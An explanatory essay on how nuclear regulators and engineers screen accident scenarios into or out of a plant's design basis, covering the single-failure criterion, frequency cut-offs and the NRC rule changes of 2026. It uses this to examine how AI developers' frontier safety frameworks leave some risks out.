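# Design-basis and credible-scenario screening in nuclear and process safety, and what it implies for excluding AI risks

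## What it means to leave a risk out of a safety framework

In safety screening, engineers and regulators decide which possible accidents a facility must withstand and which they may set aside. Nuclear regulators do this when they fix a reactor's design basis, the conditions and events that the plant must be shown to survive. Chemical engineers do it when they separate credible accident scenarios, which they analyse or protect against, from the rest. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now make a similar choice. Many have published policies on severe risks, and each policy covers some kinds of risk and omits others.

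Designers have to choose which accidents to analyze. A large plant has thousands of pumps, valves, breakers and cables, and any of them can fail alone or together with others, during a storm or during maintenance. Even twenty components that either work or fail give more than a million combinations. Designers don't have the money or time to analyze every possible accident, so a reader learns fairly little from the mere fact that a safety document omits one. The reader also needs to know how it came to be omitted and what, if anything, the engineers did about it afterwards.

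### A pump that loses power

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped. In a simple reactor cooling system, an electric pump pushes water past the fuel to carry the heat away. The pump normally runs on power from the grid. If the grid fails, two diesel generators start up and power the pump. If both generators also fail, the pump stops, the water boils off and the fuel overheats.

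Safety engineers distinguish between a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk, which is how probable that harm is and how severe it would be. Hot nuclear fuel is a hazard, and cooling pumps lower the risk without removing the hazard. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably.

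Outside threats such as earthquakes and floods are hazards too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) gives an example in which the hazard is earthquakes in general. After a weak earthquake, with a ground acceleration of 0.1 g, the operators typically shut the reactor down manually. If the acceleration is three or five times as high, analysts typically assume that the plant loses power from the grid.

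Losing the grid is an initiating event, which is the first failure or outside shock in a chain. A scenario is the chain from the initiating event to the outcome. "The grid fails, both diesels fail, the pump stops, the fuel overheats" is one scenario, and "the grid fails, a diesel starts, the pump keeps running" is another. Electropedia's *postulated initiating event* (2014), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical engineering, gives the standard definition of that term as an event "identified during design" that might result in an incident or accident. An event that nobody thought of during design therefore does not meet the definition, even if it later causes an accident.

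To say how often a scenario will happen, engineers need two kinds of number, which the NRC warns against confusing. A frequency is an expected number of occurrences per unit of time. A probability is a plain number between zero and one. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the grid fails once in twenty years, a frequency of 0.05 per year, and that each diesel fails on 2% of the occasions when the plant needs it, a probability of 0.02. If the two diesels fail independently, and nobody restores power in time, the frequency of the overheating scenario is

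0.05 per year × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per year,

or once in 50,000 years.

That multiplication is valid only if the diesels fail independently. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several protections at once, and for diesel generators the NRC lists a plugged radiator, bad fuel oil and faulty bearings among the possible causes. Suppose a tenth of each diesel's failures come from a cause that stops both. Shared causes then contribute 0.002 to the probability that both fail, and separate causes only about 0.0003. The frequency of the scenario rises to roughly 0.00012 per year, or once in about 8,600 years, which is nearly six times the earlier estimate even though each diesel is as reliable as before.

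Engineers try to counter shared causes of failure by using two or more systems for the same job that differ in manufacturer, working principle or design team. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this diversity. A pump driven by a steam turbine would still work if both diesels failed, but the NRC points out that turbine-driven and electric pumps can still fail together because they share an environment.

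A probabilistic risk assessment does this arithmetic for a whole plant. Analysts list the initiating events, trace the scenarios that could follow, assign frequencies and probabilities, and add up the frequencies of the scenarios that end in damaged fuel. Further stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how it would affect people nearby. Regulators were screening accidents well before they had such numbers. The US regulator, in a passage reproduced in a University of Idaho course text, dates its systematic use of accident probabilities to 1975 and explains that it wrote many of its early rules from experience, test results and expert judgment.

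The last concept, defence in depth, means having successive layers of protection, each there in case the one before it fails. In the example, the diesels back up the grid, a containment building surrounds the reactor in case the fuel melts anyway, and there is an evacuation plan in case the building leaks. The idea is central to nuclear regulation but hard to define. The NRC left the formal definition open in its 2013 glossary because a definition needed the commissioners' approval, and listed four different usages instead.

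A layer of this kind can work against an accident that nobody foresaw. The containment building holds in radioactive steam whichever pipe has burst. For that reason, the NRC (1999) treated defence in depth as a fallback for regulators when the uncertainties in a risk assessment are too large for a decision, especially when the assessment is incomplete. This seems a sensible but only partial answer to unforeseen accidents, because a shared cause that nobody has noticed may disable several layers at once.

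### Four ways of leaving a scenario out

Now suppose both diesels draw their oil from a single tank, so one bad delivery would stop them both. Four different things can happen to this scenario, and after an accident people could say of any of them that the plant "was not designed for that".

If nobody notices the tank, the scenario has no estimated frequency and appears in no table. The NRC discusses such gaps as completeness uncertainty, which covers whatever analysts leave out of a model "either knowingly or unknowingly", and separates it from other model uncertainties because nobody can quantify it. Engineers do have systematic ways of searching. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they go through the components one by one and work out how each failure would affect the rest of the plant. They will find the problem if their list of components includes the oil tank, but not if it stops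 at the diesels. The method also considers one failure at a time, so it is poor at finding accidents that require several.

Or an engineer notices the tank and dismisses the scenario, on the ground that the plant tests every delivery of oil. This is screening in the strict sense. The NRC describes two numerical tools for it. In a bounding analysis, the analyst assumes the worst credible outcome and shows that even then the scenario would add a negligible amount to the risk. A truncation limit is a frequency or probability below which analysts drop a result from the model. Properly done, a dismissal leaves a reason on paper, and somebody else can attack the reason. (Who tests the oil? Do they test for water only?)

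In one approach to defence in depth, which the NRC labels structuralist, a system that can withstand all the worst-case credible accidents is by definition protected against any credible accident. This principle offers no assurance of protection against an accident that someone wrongly judged not to be credible.

Analysts also group scenarios, which can look like dismissal to outsiders. For example, they put a failed feedwater pump and a failed steam isolation valve in the same class because both cut off the reactor's feedwater and require the same response from the plant. The list may not name the valve failure, but if the grouping is sound, the plant is still protected against it.

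A third possibility is that the analysts keep the bad oil in the model and estimate how often it would happen and how many hours the operators would have, but the owner then decides to change nothing. They have analysed the scenario without designing against it. Nuclear engineers call such cases beyond-design-basis accidents, which the NRC describes as possible but which designers judge too unlikely to consider fully in the design. The NRC adds that risk assessments of operating light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, have focused almost exclusively on these accidents. Engineers have therefore closely studied many accidents that lie outside a reactor's design basis, so the decision not to design against an event is not automatically a precedent for leaving it out of the analysis.

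Finally, the owner may design against the scenario in part, say by installing a battery that runs the pump for eight hours, which protects the plant against bad oil for only that long. Such limits are ordinary in risk assessment. One of the NRC's examples of a success criterion, the minimum that a safety system has to achieve, is starting within 30 minutes and running for 24 hours. Partial protection is probably the easiest exclusion to overlook, because the hazard is on the list and has a safeguard next to it. But the designers have left out anything beyond the safeguard's limit, such as a longer blackout or a higher wave. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, the owner had prepared for a smaller tsunami than the one that came.

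An outsider often cannot tell from the finished document which of these has happened. If a list has no entry for the oil tank, the analysts may never have thought of it, or they may have considered it and dropped it without writing down why. The two cases need different remedies. Engineers need a better search or a more general layer of protection to deal with a scenario that nobody has identified. If the analysts dismissed a scenario for bad reasons, someone has to recheck the reasoning, and can do so only if it was written down.

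### What AI developers publish

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it evaluates in its most capable systems and how the results determine its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve that companies published after a 2024 intergovernmental AI summit in Seoul. A typical framework has thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures for reducing the risk, commitments to pause, and some explanation of who makes decisions. Much of this takes an if-then form, in which the developer promises certain protections before going further if tests show that a model has reached a given capability.

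All of that applies only to risks the developer has included in its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that developers tend to work from predefined categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Some developers also exclude risks deliberately, by stating criteria, such as plausibility, that a risk must meet before the framework covers it. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does, and Stelling and colleagues drew their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field with so little experience of risk management.

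The choice of risk categories also has some legal weight now. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million if a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, but it is hard to see how a company could violate its framework over a risk about which the framework makes no commitments. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to supply frameworks that meet specified criteria for risk management.

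An obvious defence for a developer that omits a risk is that reactor designers do not design for every conceivable event either, and regulators still license their reactors. Some of Khlaaf's arguments would strengthen this defence. General-purpose AI models have no defined operating envelope, the set of conditions in which a system should behave properly. Khlaaf argues that without one, the models have too many applications, and therefore too many risks, for anyone to assess. On that view, an AI developer is even less able than a reactor designer to plan for every risk.

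The same observation can count against the defence. Engineers can call a reactor scenario too rare to matter largely because a reactor stands on one site, does one job, and has many parts with measured failure rates. Software fails because of how people designed it, not through random wear, so Khlaaf considers hardware techniques such as fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine, unsuitable for AI systems. If that is right, a developer who dismisses an AI risk as too rare may lack the data that nuclear engineers use to reach that conclusion.

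Whether accepted practice in nuclear and process safety justifies the omissions in AI developers' frameworks depends on what engineers in those fields must show before they exclude a scenario and what they must still do about it afterwards. It also depends on how sound their exclusions have proved in real accidents, and on whether an AI developer that leaves out a risk is doing the same thing as those engineers.

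## Design-basis accidents: what a nuclear plant must be built to withstand

In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build a reactor in the United States sent a hazards report to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC. The report described what engineers called the maximum credible accident, the believable accident with the worst effects, and estimated how much radiation people nearby would receive. Today's lists of design-basis accidents grew out of these calculations.

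The companies' estimates varied widely. In a 1959 report, the AEC's licensing director attributed this partly to differences between reactors "but even more to the different engineering judgments" of the analysts. *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019), which an NRC engineer submitted to his own agency as a private individual, quotes the report. Applicants also suggested their own limits for an acceptable dose. The AEC decided case by case, and people asked it for more definite criteria.

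### The maximum credible accident

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), a three-page rule that became Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 100), required an applicant to assume a release of radioactive material from the core at least as hazardous as any accident "considered credible" would produce. The applicant then had to draw boundaries around the reactor. The inner boundary had to be far enough away that a person standing there for the first two hours of the release would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. (The rem is an older unit of radiation dose, and 100 rem make one sievert.) The same limits applied to someone who stayed at the edge of a larger, thinly populated zone while the whole radioactive cloud passed. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people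 had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than that outer edge.

The AEC took 25 rem from the emergency dose that a radiation worker might receive once in a lifetime, and warned that it did not consider such a dose acceptable for the public. Parillo considers the thyroid figure somewhat arbitrary, because the radiation standards of the time would have suggested 150 rem.

DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, supplied a worked calculation to go with the rule. Nuclear engineers usually call their report TID-14844. For water-cooled reactors they took the complete rupture of a major cooling pipe, followed by melting of the fuel. They assumed that all of the core's noble gases, half of its halogens (the chemical group that includes iodine) and 1% of its solids escape into the reactor building. Half of that iodine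 then sticks to surfaces, and the building leaks 0.1% of its contents per day. The share of the core's iodine that gets outside on the first day is therefore

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00025,

or 0.025%, of which about a twelfth escapes in the first two hours.

None of these numbers is a frequency. DiNunno and colleagues wrote that engineers could not yet put numbers on all the factors that mattered, or predict with confidence how often safety equipment would malfunction. They quoted an earlier study from Brookhaven in which some experts had refused to estimate the likelihood of a major accident because they thought such a number would be meaningless, while others had offered estimates. All of them agreed that the likelihood was exceedingly low, even though they disagreed about whether it could be estimated.

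The experts did have reasons for their judgement. Fuel would melt after a pipe break only if the systems that flood or spray the core also failed or proved too weak. DiNunno and colleagues also made pessimistic assumptions where they could. They thought natural processes would probably remove more of the iodine than they had assumed, and they left out of their calculation sprays and filters that might cut the release by a further factor of 10 to 1,000.

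But they were optimistic in assuming that the reactor building would stay intact. An accident that melted the fuel and also broke open the building would release far more. The AEC knew that accidents worse than its supposed upper limit were "conceivable, although highly improbable", and gave this as one reason for keeping reactors away from towns. According to Parillo, a 1961 draft was blunter, and one of its objectives was that even an accident "not normally considered credible" should not kill a catastrophic number of people. Several commenters objected to that wording. The AEC left the objective out of the final rule but kept the distance requirement, so the rule still gave the public some protection against accidents the AEC had dismissed.

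The AEC also asked for more protection where it had less experience. *Reactor Site Criteria* applied mainly to familiar reactor types. For a novel design, the AEC expected the distance from people, or the engineered safeguards, to reflect the lack of certainty "that only experience can provide". The early *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors* tied an unproven reactor's isolation to how uncertain engineers were about its behaviour. The AEC called the whole 1962 rule an interim guide because of "insufficient experience". In the current version, eCFR's *§ 100.1 Purpose*, the NRC refers instead to "a substantial base of knowledge" about reactors.

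### From one accident to many

Part 100 dealt with where a company could put a reactor. In 1971 the AEC added the General Design Criteria, which deal with what the reactor's equipment must be able to do. They form Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, and CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* reproduces the text as of August 2026. The criteria require the cooling, power and containment systems to work in "postulated accidents". These include losses of coolant from broken pipes and accidents in which a control rod, which absorbs neutrons and so holds back the chain reaction, shoots or drops out of the core. Engineers call such accidents design-basis accidents.

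The legal vocabulary around design-basis accidents is confusing because a plant's "design bases" describe its equipment. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, reproduces the legal definition from 10 CFR 50.2. Design bases are information about what a piece of equipment must do, together with the values that engineers chose as "reference bounds for design". For an emergency diesel generator, the function might be to power the cooling pumps when the grid fails, and one of the values might be the number of seconds it has to start. Many of these values come from the list of design-basis accidents.

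The NRC's *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* describes how the regulator and the industry also disagreed about what this definition meant. Inspectors had found that some plants were not maintaining their design-basis information as the rules required, and many owners then began programmes to find or recreate missing documents. It is hard to check whether an old exclusion was sound if nobody can find the values the designers used.

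A design-basis event is anything that safety equipment must keep working through, including an earthquake or a flood. The narrower term "design-basis accident" means a postulated accident that engineers analyse under prescribed pessimistic rules. For example, a broken cooling pipe is a design-basis accident, and the water flow that an emergency pump must then deliver is part of the pump's design bases. The general definitions in 10 CFR 50.2 do not yet include "design-basis event". The licence-renewal rule in eCFR's *§ 54.4 Scope*, for example, takes the definition from a separate rule on electrical equipment.

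The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would define both design-basis and beyond-design-basis events in 10 CFR 50.2, and draft guidance would supply numerical thresholds for sorting them. The proposal follows a presidential order to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". It would also let designers depart from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption and propose a different accident in place of the control-rod accidents. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman hoped to put a final version before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

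### A broken pipe, step by step

Suppose a reactor has two identical sets of emergency cooling pumps, A and B, each with its own diesel generator, and its designers want to show that the reactor would survive a large pipe break.

Designers begin by assuming that the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks clean through and spills water from both ends. Appendix A makes this the upper limit for loss-of-coolant accidents. Designers do not have to estimate how often it would happen, and DiNunno and colleagues thought a complete break extremely unlikely. After the break, the pressure drops, the remaining water flashes to steam, and the chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat.

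The designers then assume that the plant has lost power from the grid. Under Criterion 17, the on-site power supply must keep the core cooled in an accident even when the off-site supply has failed. The pumps therefore cannot run until the diesel generators have started.

The designers then look for the one additional failure that would do the most damage. Appendix A defines a single failure as an occurrence that stops a component from doing its safety job, and counts any failures that result from it as part of the same failure. If diesel B does not start, all the B pumps are useless, but this counts as one failure. It is worse than a stuck valve on one B pump, so the designers assume that the diesel fails. The requirement to survive any one such failure, called the single-failure criterion, is a large part of why reactors have duplicate emergency systems.

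Designers may count only on safety-related equipment, which the NRC's glossary page *Safety related* defines as equipment that the plant relies on to keep working during and after design-basis events. They may not include an ordinary pump elsewhere on the site in the calculation, even though it might well help in a real accident.

That leaves set A. The designers calculate how hot the fuel gets before the A pumps cover it with water again, and compare the peak temperature with the NRC's limit. If it exceeds the limit, they need larger pumps, a diesel generator that starts faster, or a third set.

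They check the dose separately, assuming that much of the core melts even though they have just shown that the pumps would prevent it. This makes sense as defence in depth, because the reactor building must then keep the dose within limits even if the cooling fails. For newer plants, the NRC has replaced the two limits of 1962 with a single limit of 25 rem on a combined measure of dose to the whole body and the organs. The limit for control room operators is 5 rem for the whole accident. Parillo objects that the calculation allows a member of the public five times as much in two hours as it allows a trained operator over thirty days. He also cautions against reading the results as forecasts of the doses people would receive, since they are mainly used to decide how good the equipment must be.

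Designers can use such a dose calculation to argue for a site as well as to improve a plant. Parillo reports that in the late 1970s, people within the NRC worried that almost any site would pass if the plant had enough engineered safety features. A task force recommended replacing calculated doses with fixed distances, but many commenters objected to the resulting proposal, and in 1996 the NRC decided to keep the calculations.

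The single-failure criterion is also a way of counting failures, with no regard to how probable they are. Suppose (the figure is invented) that a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 years, and keep the earlier 2% chance that a diesel fails. A pipe break together with one failed diesel then happens 0.0000002 times per year, and the plant must be able to survive it. In the earlier example, the grid failed and both diesels failed independently 0.00002 times per year. That is a hundred times as often, but because it takes two separate failures the single-failure criterion does not require the plant to survive it. (US regulators later added separate duties for such blackouts.)

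The criterion has had two known gaps from the start. The AEC listed "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of duplicate equipment, which engineers would now call common-cause failures, among the matters the General Design Criteria did not yet settle. It also left open when designers should consider the failure of a passive part of a water system, such as an emergency cooling pipe. CustomsMobile's 2026 copy of the criteria still lists both as unfinished. Applicants must consider them anyway, without a fixed rule for how to do so.

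The same event can also be inside a plant's design basis for one purpose and outside it for another. When a large pipe breaks, it can whip and smash nearby equipment. Under Criterion 4, designers may leave this whipping out of the design basis if NRC-approved analyses show that a rupture is extremely improbable. This exclusion covers only the mechanical damage, so the emergency pumps must still be able to cope with the loss of water.

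### Earthquakes, floods and short records

Early regulators based their rules for natural hazards on past events. The 1962 rule required designers to follow building codes for areas with similar earthquake histories and to site plants at least a quarter of a mile from any known active fault. Criterion 2 of the General Design Criteria is broader and requires a plant's safety equipment to withstand earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, floods and tsunamis. Designers start from the most severe event historically reported for the site and its surroundings, then add a margin because the records may be inaccurate, sparse or short. The plant must also withstand suitable combinations of a natural event with normal operation or an accident.

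This rule is useful because it needs no model of how often floods or earthquakes occur, and because it stops a company from dismissing an event as incredible when it has already happened nearby.

Designing for the worst event on record works less well when the record is short. Suppose that reliable flood records at a site go back 100 years, that the plant will run for 40, and that floods vary randomly from year to year with no trend. The worst flood of all 140 years is equally likely to fall in any of them, so a plant built exactly to the historical maximum has a 40/140, or about 29%, chance of facing a larger flood while it is running. Rare events are also likely to be missing from the record. A flood that occurs once in 1,000 years on average has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a 100-year record. The safety margin has to make up for both problems, and Criterion 2 does not specify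 how large it should be.

Someone also has to decide which past events to count. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the "Design-Basis Event"*, a commentary on an NRC task force's report after the Fukushima accident, notes that the planner of New Orleans's flood defences excluded some past hurricanes as outliers. The task force found that methods of choosing the design event could differ between nuclear plants. The commentary adds that people tend to misread the result. Those who live behind a levee built for the "100-year storm" may think they are safe for a century, but the chance of such a storm is 1% each year, or about 26% over 30 years.

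### Whether the worst accident covers the rest

Analysing the maximum credible accident was attractive partly because it saved work. Engineers call the argument bounding: if a plant can cope with the worst accident, it can also cope with any less severe one, so they don't have to analyse each smaller accident in detail. Bounding was especially useful in choosing a site because, as DiNunno and colleagues pointed out, the AEC had to judge the site before the designers had settled many details of the reactor.

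Bounding is sound when accidents differ only in size. For example, if a reactor building stays intact and leaks at a fixed rate, an accident that releases less of every radioactive substance into the building produces a smaller dose outside under the same weather. Designers can therefore bound the dose by assuming the largest release of each substance, without knowing which pipe broke.

Cooling the core is a different problem, because small and large breaks require different pumps. After a large break, the pressure in the reactor falls quickly, and pumps that move a lot of water at low pressure can refill it. After a small break, the pressure may stay too high for those pumps to push any water in, so the plant also needs high-pressure pumps. The water also drains more slowly, which gives the operators more time but also more opportunity to misread what is happening, as they did at Three Mile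 Island in 1979. A plant with excellent protection against the largest break could therefore still suffer severe core damage from a smaller one.

The wording of Appendix A allows for this. Its definition of loss-of-coolant accidents covers breaks of every size, "up to and including" the rupture of the largest pipe, if coolant leaks faster than the normal make-up system can replace it. The AEC listed the type, size and orientation of breaks among the matters that still needed work.

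Analysing many sizes of pipe break helps only with accidents that start with a broken pipe. DiNunno and colleagues wanted engineers to identify the foreseeable types of accident at a plant systematically before picking the maximum credible one. NRC staff recommend much the same order in *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, an early draft guide that is not an official NRC position. Designers would first search for possible accidents across all of the plant's sources of radioactive material, internal and external hazards, and operating states. In one approach under discussion, they would then select a bounding event, which would bound only the accidents their search had found.

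## Frequency cut-offs and how far a very small probability can be trusted

A thorough search for possible accidents finds more than designers can fully design against. For ordinary water-cooled reactors, designers could start from a customary list of events and judge for themselves how common each one was. That works badly for a reactor cooled by molten salt or helium, where many of the customary events cannot happen and unfamiliar ones can. Regulators and companies therefore increasingly use frequency cut-offs. They estimate how often each event would happen, and designers may give less attention, or none, to events below a chosen frequency.

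These frequencies are small, so engineers write them as powers of ten. A frequency of 10⁻² per year means once in a hundred years on average, 10⁻⁴ once in ten thousand, and 10⁻⁷ once in ten million.

### An early test for nearby hazards

Section 2.2.3 of the Standard Review Plan (NUREG-0800), the manual that NRC staff use to check applications, sets one of the older US cut-offs. It covers accidents outside the plant, such as an explosion on a nearby railway or a leak of toxic gas from a neighbouring factory. An applicant has to design against such a hazard if the probability that it gives people doses above the legal limit is more than about 10⁻⁷ per year. Good data on rare accidents are scarce, so the staff will also accept an estimate of about 10⁻⁶ per year if there are reasonable qualitative arguments that the true figure is lower.

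The frequency in this test is that of the excessive dose, which may be far lower than that of the explosion. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a tanker explodes near a plant once in 10,000 years, and that one such explosion in a thousand would do enough damage to cause the dose. The result is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per year, and the owner may be able to leave the explosion out of the design basis even though it is a thousand times as frequent as the cut-off. Two cut-offs with the same number can therefore differ greatly in strictness, depending on whether they apply to initiating events, to whole scenarios or to harm. (Chemical companies' cut-offs need the same care.)

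### Bands for a whole plant

NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), usually called NEI 18-04, contains a more general scheme. NEI wrote it for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant, and the NRC has endorsed it. Designers sort event sequences, which is another name for scenarios, into three bands:

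- anticipated events, at 10⁻² per plant-year and above, which people expect to see during the plant's life
- design-basis events, from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁴
- beyond-design-basis events, from 10⁻⁴ down to 5 × 10⁻⁷, or once in two million years

The number of reactors at a plant can change how an event is classified. Suppose a plant has ten small reactors, each of which would suffer a certain leak once in 50,000 years. The frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year for each reactor, which would put the leak beyond the design basis, but it is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year for the whole plant, so the leak is a design-basis event.

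Designers analyse each event according to its band. From each design-basis event they derive a design-basis accident, in which they assume that only the safety-related equipment works. They must show that even a pessimistic estimate of the dose at the site boundary stays within the legal limit. For a beyond-design-basis event, they may assume that the plant's ordinary equipment responds as expected. NEI considers the single-failure criterion unnecessary in this scheme, because the new reactors combine several kinds of safety feature and designers must assess defence in depth separately.

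NEI also sets a target line relating frequency to dose. It runs from 1 rem for an event at 10⁻² per plant-year, through 25 rem at 10⁻⁴, to 750 rem at 5 × 10⁻⁷, a dose that would kill most people without treatment. Multiplying frequency by dose gives 0.01, 0.0025 and about 0.0004 rem per year, so the target allows a lower average dose from rare disasters than from frequent small releases. Designers use the line to see which events need the most attention, and NEI warns against treating it as a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable results.

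The lowest limit, 5 × 10⁻⁷, equals the NRC's goal for the risk of early death from an accident, averaged over people within a mile of the site boundary. An event rarer than that cannot exceed the goal by itself, even if it kills everyone nearby. That would be a sensible reason to give one such event less attention, but many of them together could exceed the goal.

Events below the limit stay in the risk assessment. Designers use them to look for cliff-edge effects, where a slightly worse event has much worse consequences, as when a flood rises a few centimetres above a wall.

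### A hundred small scenarios

The frequency of a scenario depends partly on how finely analysts divide up the possibilities. Suppose that once in 20,000 years, a coolant pipe breaks and the emergency pumps fail. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, this scenario lies well inside the beyond-design-basis band. Now suppose an analyst divides the pipe into a hundred equally vulnerable sections and lists a separate scenario for each. Each has a frequency of only 5 × 10⁻⁷, although together they are as frequent as before:

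100 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

Each scenario is now exactly at the limit. One more section would put them all below it without making the plant any safer.

NEI addresses this by grouping event sequences into families. The sequences in a family have a similar initiating event, challenge the same safety functions, cause a similar plant response, and end in a similar state with a similar release, if any. Analysts add up the members' frequencies and use the total to choose the family's band. The hundred pipe breaks would probably form one family, and designers would have to keep it.

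Grouping helps less when the hundred scenarios have little in common. A cable fire, a dropped container of fuel and a tornado may each fall below the limit, but they would not be grouped together. NEI therefore also limits total risk. Events that expose someone at the site boundary to more than 0.1 rem should together occur no more than once a year. The average person within a mile of the boundary should have a risk of early death no higher than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and the average person within ten miles should have a risk of fatal cancer no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

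These totals include the events in the three bands. NEI's instructions for calculating the totals do not mention events below the lowest limit, so many dissimilar small scenarios could pass both checks. Analysts keep those scenarios in the risk assessment, so they can add them up, and it would be prudent to do so before dismissing any.

Analysts normally classify a family by its mean frequency, but they also calculate a range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, that they think probably contains the true value. If the range crosses a boundary between two bands, they evaluate the family in both. For example, a family with a mean of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is a beyond-design-basis event that designers must also treat as a design-basis event.

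At the lowest limit, NEI is less consistent. Its table of definitions uses the mean, but its sorting instructions use the 95th percentile. The table would exclude a family with a mean of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and a 95th percentile of 8 × 10⁻⁷, but the instructions would keep it. The instructions seem the better rule because they make it harder to dismiss an event that analysts know little about.

Even so, the range includes only the uncertainty that analysts have quantified. NEI acknowledges that a risk assessment may miss some uncertainty, such as doubt about whether the model has the right form, and leaves this to the separate review of defence in depth.

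### The US changes of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, new rules for licensing commercial reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that companies can choose whether to use Part 53, and that it makes probabilistic risk assessment central, whereas under the older rules such assessments mostly complement other methods. Part 53 classifies event sequences as anticipated, unlikely or very unlikely. The NRC gives numbers for these categories only in the preamble, where it uses the industry's bands as illustrations.

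NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction* (2026) restored the minus signs missing from five exponents in the framework as first printed two weeks earlier. Without the minus sign, 10⁻² per plant-year became 10², or a hundred times a year.

The July 2026 proposal would add thresholds to the older rules as well. The president's order called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, and the NRC also gives a practical reason. Applicants have usually taken their design-basis events from a chapter of the Standard Review Plan that suits large water-cooled reactors. For other designs, it can be unclear which equipment needs the strictest quality controls, and designers may have to analyse accidents that are not credible.

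The NRC also draws on its experience with blackouts and with accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down. It imposed special rules for both after finding that the original design-basis events did not cover them. It concluded that plants can handle such events adequately without the full treatment required for design-basis events, and it wants a formal category for them.

The proposed thresholds are in draft guide DG-1454. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers to its chairman, describes them. The thresholds differ from the industry's bands in several ways.

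| | Industry bands (2019) | Draft NRC guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts count | Families of whole scenarios, per plant-year | Initiating events, per reactor-year |
| Design basis | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², with anticipated events in a separate band above | 10⁻⁴ and above, including anticipated events |
| Beyond design basis | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, plus events that other rules require |
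| Below the lowest limit | Stays in the risk assessment as a check for cliff-edge effects | "Non-credible"; needs no evaluation unless another rule requires it |
| Uncertainty | Mean, with evaluation in both bands if the range crosses a boundary | Upper 95% confidence bound |

The NRC chose initiating events because applicants would typically need a full risk assessment to estimate the frequency of whole scenarios, and it did not want to add that burden to the older rules. An initiating event is at least as frequent as any scenario it starts, so the same cut-off would exclude less when applied to initiating events. In the earlier cooling-pump example, the grid fails once in twenty years, which makes the failure a design-basis event under the draft guide. The scenario in which both diesels then fail independently has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year and is beyond the design basis in NEI's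 scheme.

Under the draft guide, designers would still apply the single-failure criterion to the grid failure, so they would not necessarily have to protect the plant against the loss of both diesels. Only the separate regulation on blackouts covers that case. There may be no such regulation for a comparable combination of failures in a new type of reactor.

The draft guide's use of the upper confidence bound is cautious. Suppose an analyst's central estimate for an event is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year, but the upper bound is ten times as high because there is little evidence. The event stays on the list because its upper bound is 2 × 10⁻⁶, and an applicant could remove it only by finding better evidence or changing the design. But an event with an upper bound of 7 × 10⁻⁷ could be dropped under the draft guide even if it led straight to a large release, while NEI's sorting instructions would keep it.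 The NRC accepts that its new definition could remove some events from consideration altogether.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considers the overall approach viable but has several objections. The thresholds cover only frequency, and the committee suggests adding consequence criteria for each category. It also expects confusion because the draft guide and the industry scheme define "design-basis event" differently and attach different numbers to it, and because Part 50 would still not define "design-basis accident".

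The most serious objection from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concerns defence in depth. According to the draft guide, a design that complies with the older rules inherently has enough of it. The committee agrees for large water-cooled reactors, but points out that the special rules on blackouts and failed shutdowns came from experience with those reactors. Reactors with novel coolants may have different weaknesses, and nobody has run enough of them to find out. The objection seems right, because if designers may ignore events below a cut-off, the plant needs some protection that does not depend on the estimates. The draft guide assumes that protection exists where there is the least evidence for it.

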